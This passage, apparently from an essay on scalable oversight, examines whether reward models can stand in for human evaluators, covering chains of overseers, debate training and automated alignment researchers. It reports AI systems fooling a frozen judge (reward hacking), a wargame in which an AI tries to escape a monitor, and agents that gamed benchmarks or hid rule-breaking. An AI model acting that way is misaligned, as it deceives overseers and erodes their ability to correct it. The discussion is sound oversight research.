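Developers could also leave the evaluator's verdict as it is and correct for her mistaken beliefs. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests crediting the approval to what the evaluator thought she saw. Her approval then shows that she values grasping, so training should reward real grasps.

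They assume that a person values something by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much she cares about it:

value = sum of (amount of feature × weight of feature)

The evaluator's score is based on the amounts she believes are present, while the true value is based on the actual amounts. A developer who knows her beliefs and scores may be able to work out the weights. In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories.

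| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 2 twice from story 4 leaves one unit of non-linear plot and a score of 4 − 2 = 2, so Alice gives non-linear plots a weight of 2. Story 2 then implies a weight of −1 for moral lessons. Stories 1 and 3 imply weights of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four scores are enough to predict her verdict on any story made up of these features.

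In another of their examples, a reviewer scores several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. If she doesn't notice a vulnerability in any of the others either, her scores are compatible with any weight for vulnerabilities, including one that makes them desirable. Adding a piece of code in which she does notice one settles the weight. Suppose the weight is −8, and she gave the code she misread a score of 5 because it ran correctly. The developer can then correct that score to −3 without asking her again.

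This recovers the verdict the reviewer would have given if she had noticed the vulnerability, rather than just predicting the one she would actually give, so it could be useful after she has left. However, it requires knowing what she believed about each piece of code, which preference datasets rarely record. Lang and Forré propose using large language models to represent evaluators' possible beliefs, but their paper is purely theoretical. The weights also stay fixed, so although the method can correct for something the reviewer missed, it cannot anticipate a change in what she cares about.

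### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well succession might work. It treats oversight as a game between a guard and a more capable opponent, and uses four such games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In a coding game, one model hides a backdoor in a program and another looks for it. In a wargame, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. In debate, the judge is the guard.

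The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means about a 91% chance of winning. They measured how skill at each game increased with a model's general rating, then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which each model, once overseen, oversees the next.

A chain can succeed where a single guard would probably fail, because each guard faces a smaller gap. But every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either role, and the final system is 800 points above the first guard. The formula that Engels and colleagues use gives these results:

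| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best in this example, and the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate for their own games, using the best number of steps and a final system 400 points above the first guard. It was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the wargame. For debate it was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In all four games, success became less likely as the final system became stronger.

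They also point out that the risk builds up if developers repeat the process. If each new generation carries a 10% chance of losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half by the seventh.

The figures are rough because the models were following instructions to deceive and the games were much simpler than real oversight. The researchers wrote the rules that decide who wins each game, and the calculation assumes that a system becomes a trustworthy guard once another guard has successfully overseen it. Nobody tested the premise that matters most for succession, that the new guard would judge the next system by the same standard.

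Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closer to real training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. When the judge read solutions on its own, the trained model learned to fool it, so the scores rose while accuracy fell. In another version, the trained model also played a critic that argued to the judge that a solution was wrong, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

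In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but also restricted what the critic could explain. In this experiment, the judge estimated only whether an answer was correct, not how humans would judge its tact or fairness. The researchers could tell that the judge remained reliable because they had an answer key.

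### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published some of the best evidence so far that AI systems can take over part of the work of making other AI systems safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and used safety benchmarks to decide what to try next.

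The best methods reduced all ten problems on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

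In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. This looks like a step in a succession of models, since one helped shape another's behaviour with little human involvement.

In the original blog post for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper says more modestly that evaluations specified in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine success. This wording is better because a benchmark also contains fallible human judgement. Somebody had to decide which requests count as harmful and which answers count as deceptive, and some of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader.

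Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule. The figure does not include any cheating that the monitors missed.

The results support succession for failures that people already understand well enough to measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight. If a future system failed in a way that no benchmark covered, agents optimising the existing benchmarks would have no reason to correct it, so someone would first have to recognise it as a failure.

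### A dilemma about reward models

These arguments suggest a dilemma. The version below is a reconstruction, not any author's own formulation.

1. Reward models either can carry human judgement without the evaluators or cannot.
2. If they can, people no longer need to oversee AI systems.
3. If they cannot, oversight that relies on reward models will fail where people are unable to judge, which is where they need it most.
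4. So continued human oversight is either unnecessary or ineffective where people need it most.

A model might predict verdicts accurately but be unable to revise them or have no authority to issue them. The dilemma overlooks this possibility because it assumes that a model either carries a judgement or doesn't. Some arguments for ending human oversight also don't depend on carrying judgement. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, would hand decisions to AI systems for their skill at moral reflection.

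### Why convene a committee?

The claim that accurate prediction makes oversight unnecessary came up in the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind blog post from December 2024. In the post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues recommend giving human raters AI assistants and assigning each case to a human or an AI rater, whichever is likely to judge it better. They also describe people as "definitionally accurate" about human values.

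A commenter, Charlie, objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Sophie Bridgers replied that something is a human value only if people hold it, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions cannot be aligned with human values. She was not claiming that quick answers are reliable. She imagined carefully chosen people deliberating about a series of questions. An AI system would turn their answers into a draft constitution, the participants would criticise the draft, and the system could challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent.

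Charlie answered that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system whose decision a sufficiently capable AI system could predict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a prediction made inside the AI system's own decision process.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. She thought people would have to evaluate what the system had learned. If it did well, they could be less involved, but they would still need to check it because values change, systems drift, and a system might behave differently once it was in use.

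If a system accurately predicts what a committee would decide, convening the committee adds no information about its decision. But someone has to establish that the predictions are accurate, and one way is to convene the committee for a random sample of cases that the system cannot identify in advance. If the committee agreed with the system in all 100 of the cases it heard, people could be about 95% confident that the system was wrong in fewer than 3% of cases. That would still allow up to 300 mistakes over 10,000 decisions. The checks would also have to continue as the decisions changed.

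Predicting the committee's verdict does not protect against manipulation as well as Charlie suggests. If a misleading proposal would fool the real committee, the accurate prediction is that the committee approves it. Charlie wants the AI system to learn an idea of human values that is robust to people's inconsistencies, which might avoid this problem. But such a system would sometimes have to disagree with the committee, and comparing their verdicts would not show which was right.

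Even a perfect prediction of the committee's decision would not be a decision by the committee, just as predicting a patient's consent is not consent. Accurate prediction can therefore reduce how often people need to judge, but their oversight is still necessary.

### Degrees and domains

Oversight can work with an imperfect reward model if people use the model only where it is reliable, contrary to the assumption behind the other side of the dilemma. Suppose a reward model judges 95% of 800 routine answers correctly but only 60% of 200 unusual ones, and people judge 75% of both kinds correctly. The model alone gets 880 right, and people alone get 750. If the model judges the routine answers and people judge the unusual ones, together they get 760 + 150 = 910 right.

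*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the research paper that followed the blog post, found a benefit of this kind in fact-checking. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. The method depends on the AI rater's confidence reflecting its accuracy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge was overconfident on hard problems.

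If carrying judgement is a matter of degree, the dilemma fails as a general argument. In mathematics, developers can find a reward model's errors with an answer key or a proof checker, so they can rely on the model as far as its measured accuracy allows. People judged the scientific claims that Carro and colleagues used somewhat better with help than alone, and experts could supply the right answers. Developers can ask people to judge the tone of an email.

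The dilemma still holds in domains where people cannot judge even with help and have no independent test. For example, an AI system might have to choose between two ways of organising an economy run by other AI systems, with consequences that no person could follow. A reward model might score the options correctly, but nobody could check, and results from emails or mathematics would be weak evidence of its accuracy there. Developers can avoid relying on the reward model by not giving AI systems such decisions, or by limiting them to options that people can understand and reverse.

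The boundary between these domains can also move. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, and argues that automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI assistants might help people understand more of the work, but faster and more complex work would need more oversight.

While people are available, they can judge fewer cases as a reward model proves reliable and more if it starts to fail. If the evaluators disappear, they judge none, however reliable the model is. The argument from assistance then no longer applies. The argument from succession still could, but people would need to have tested its premises before they left.
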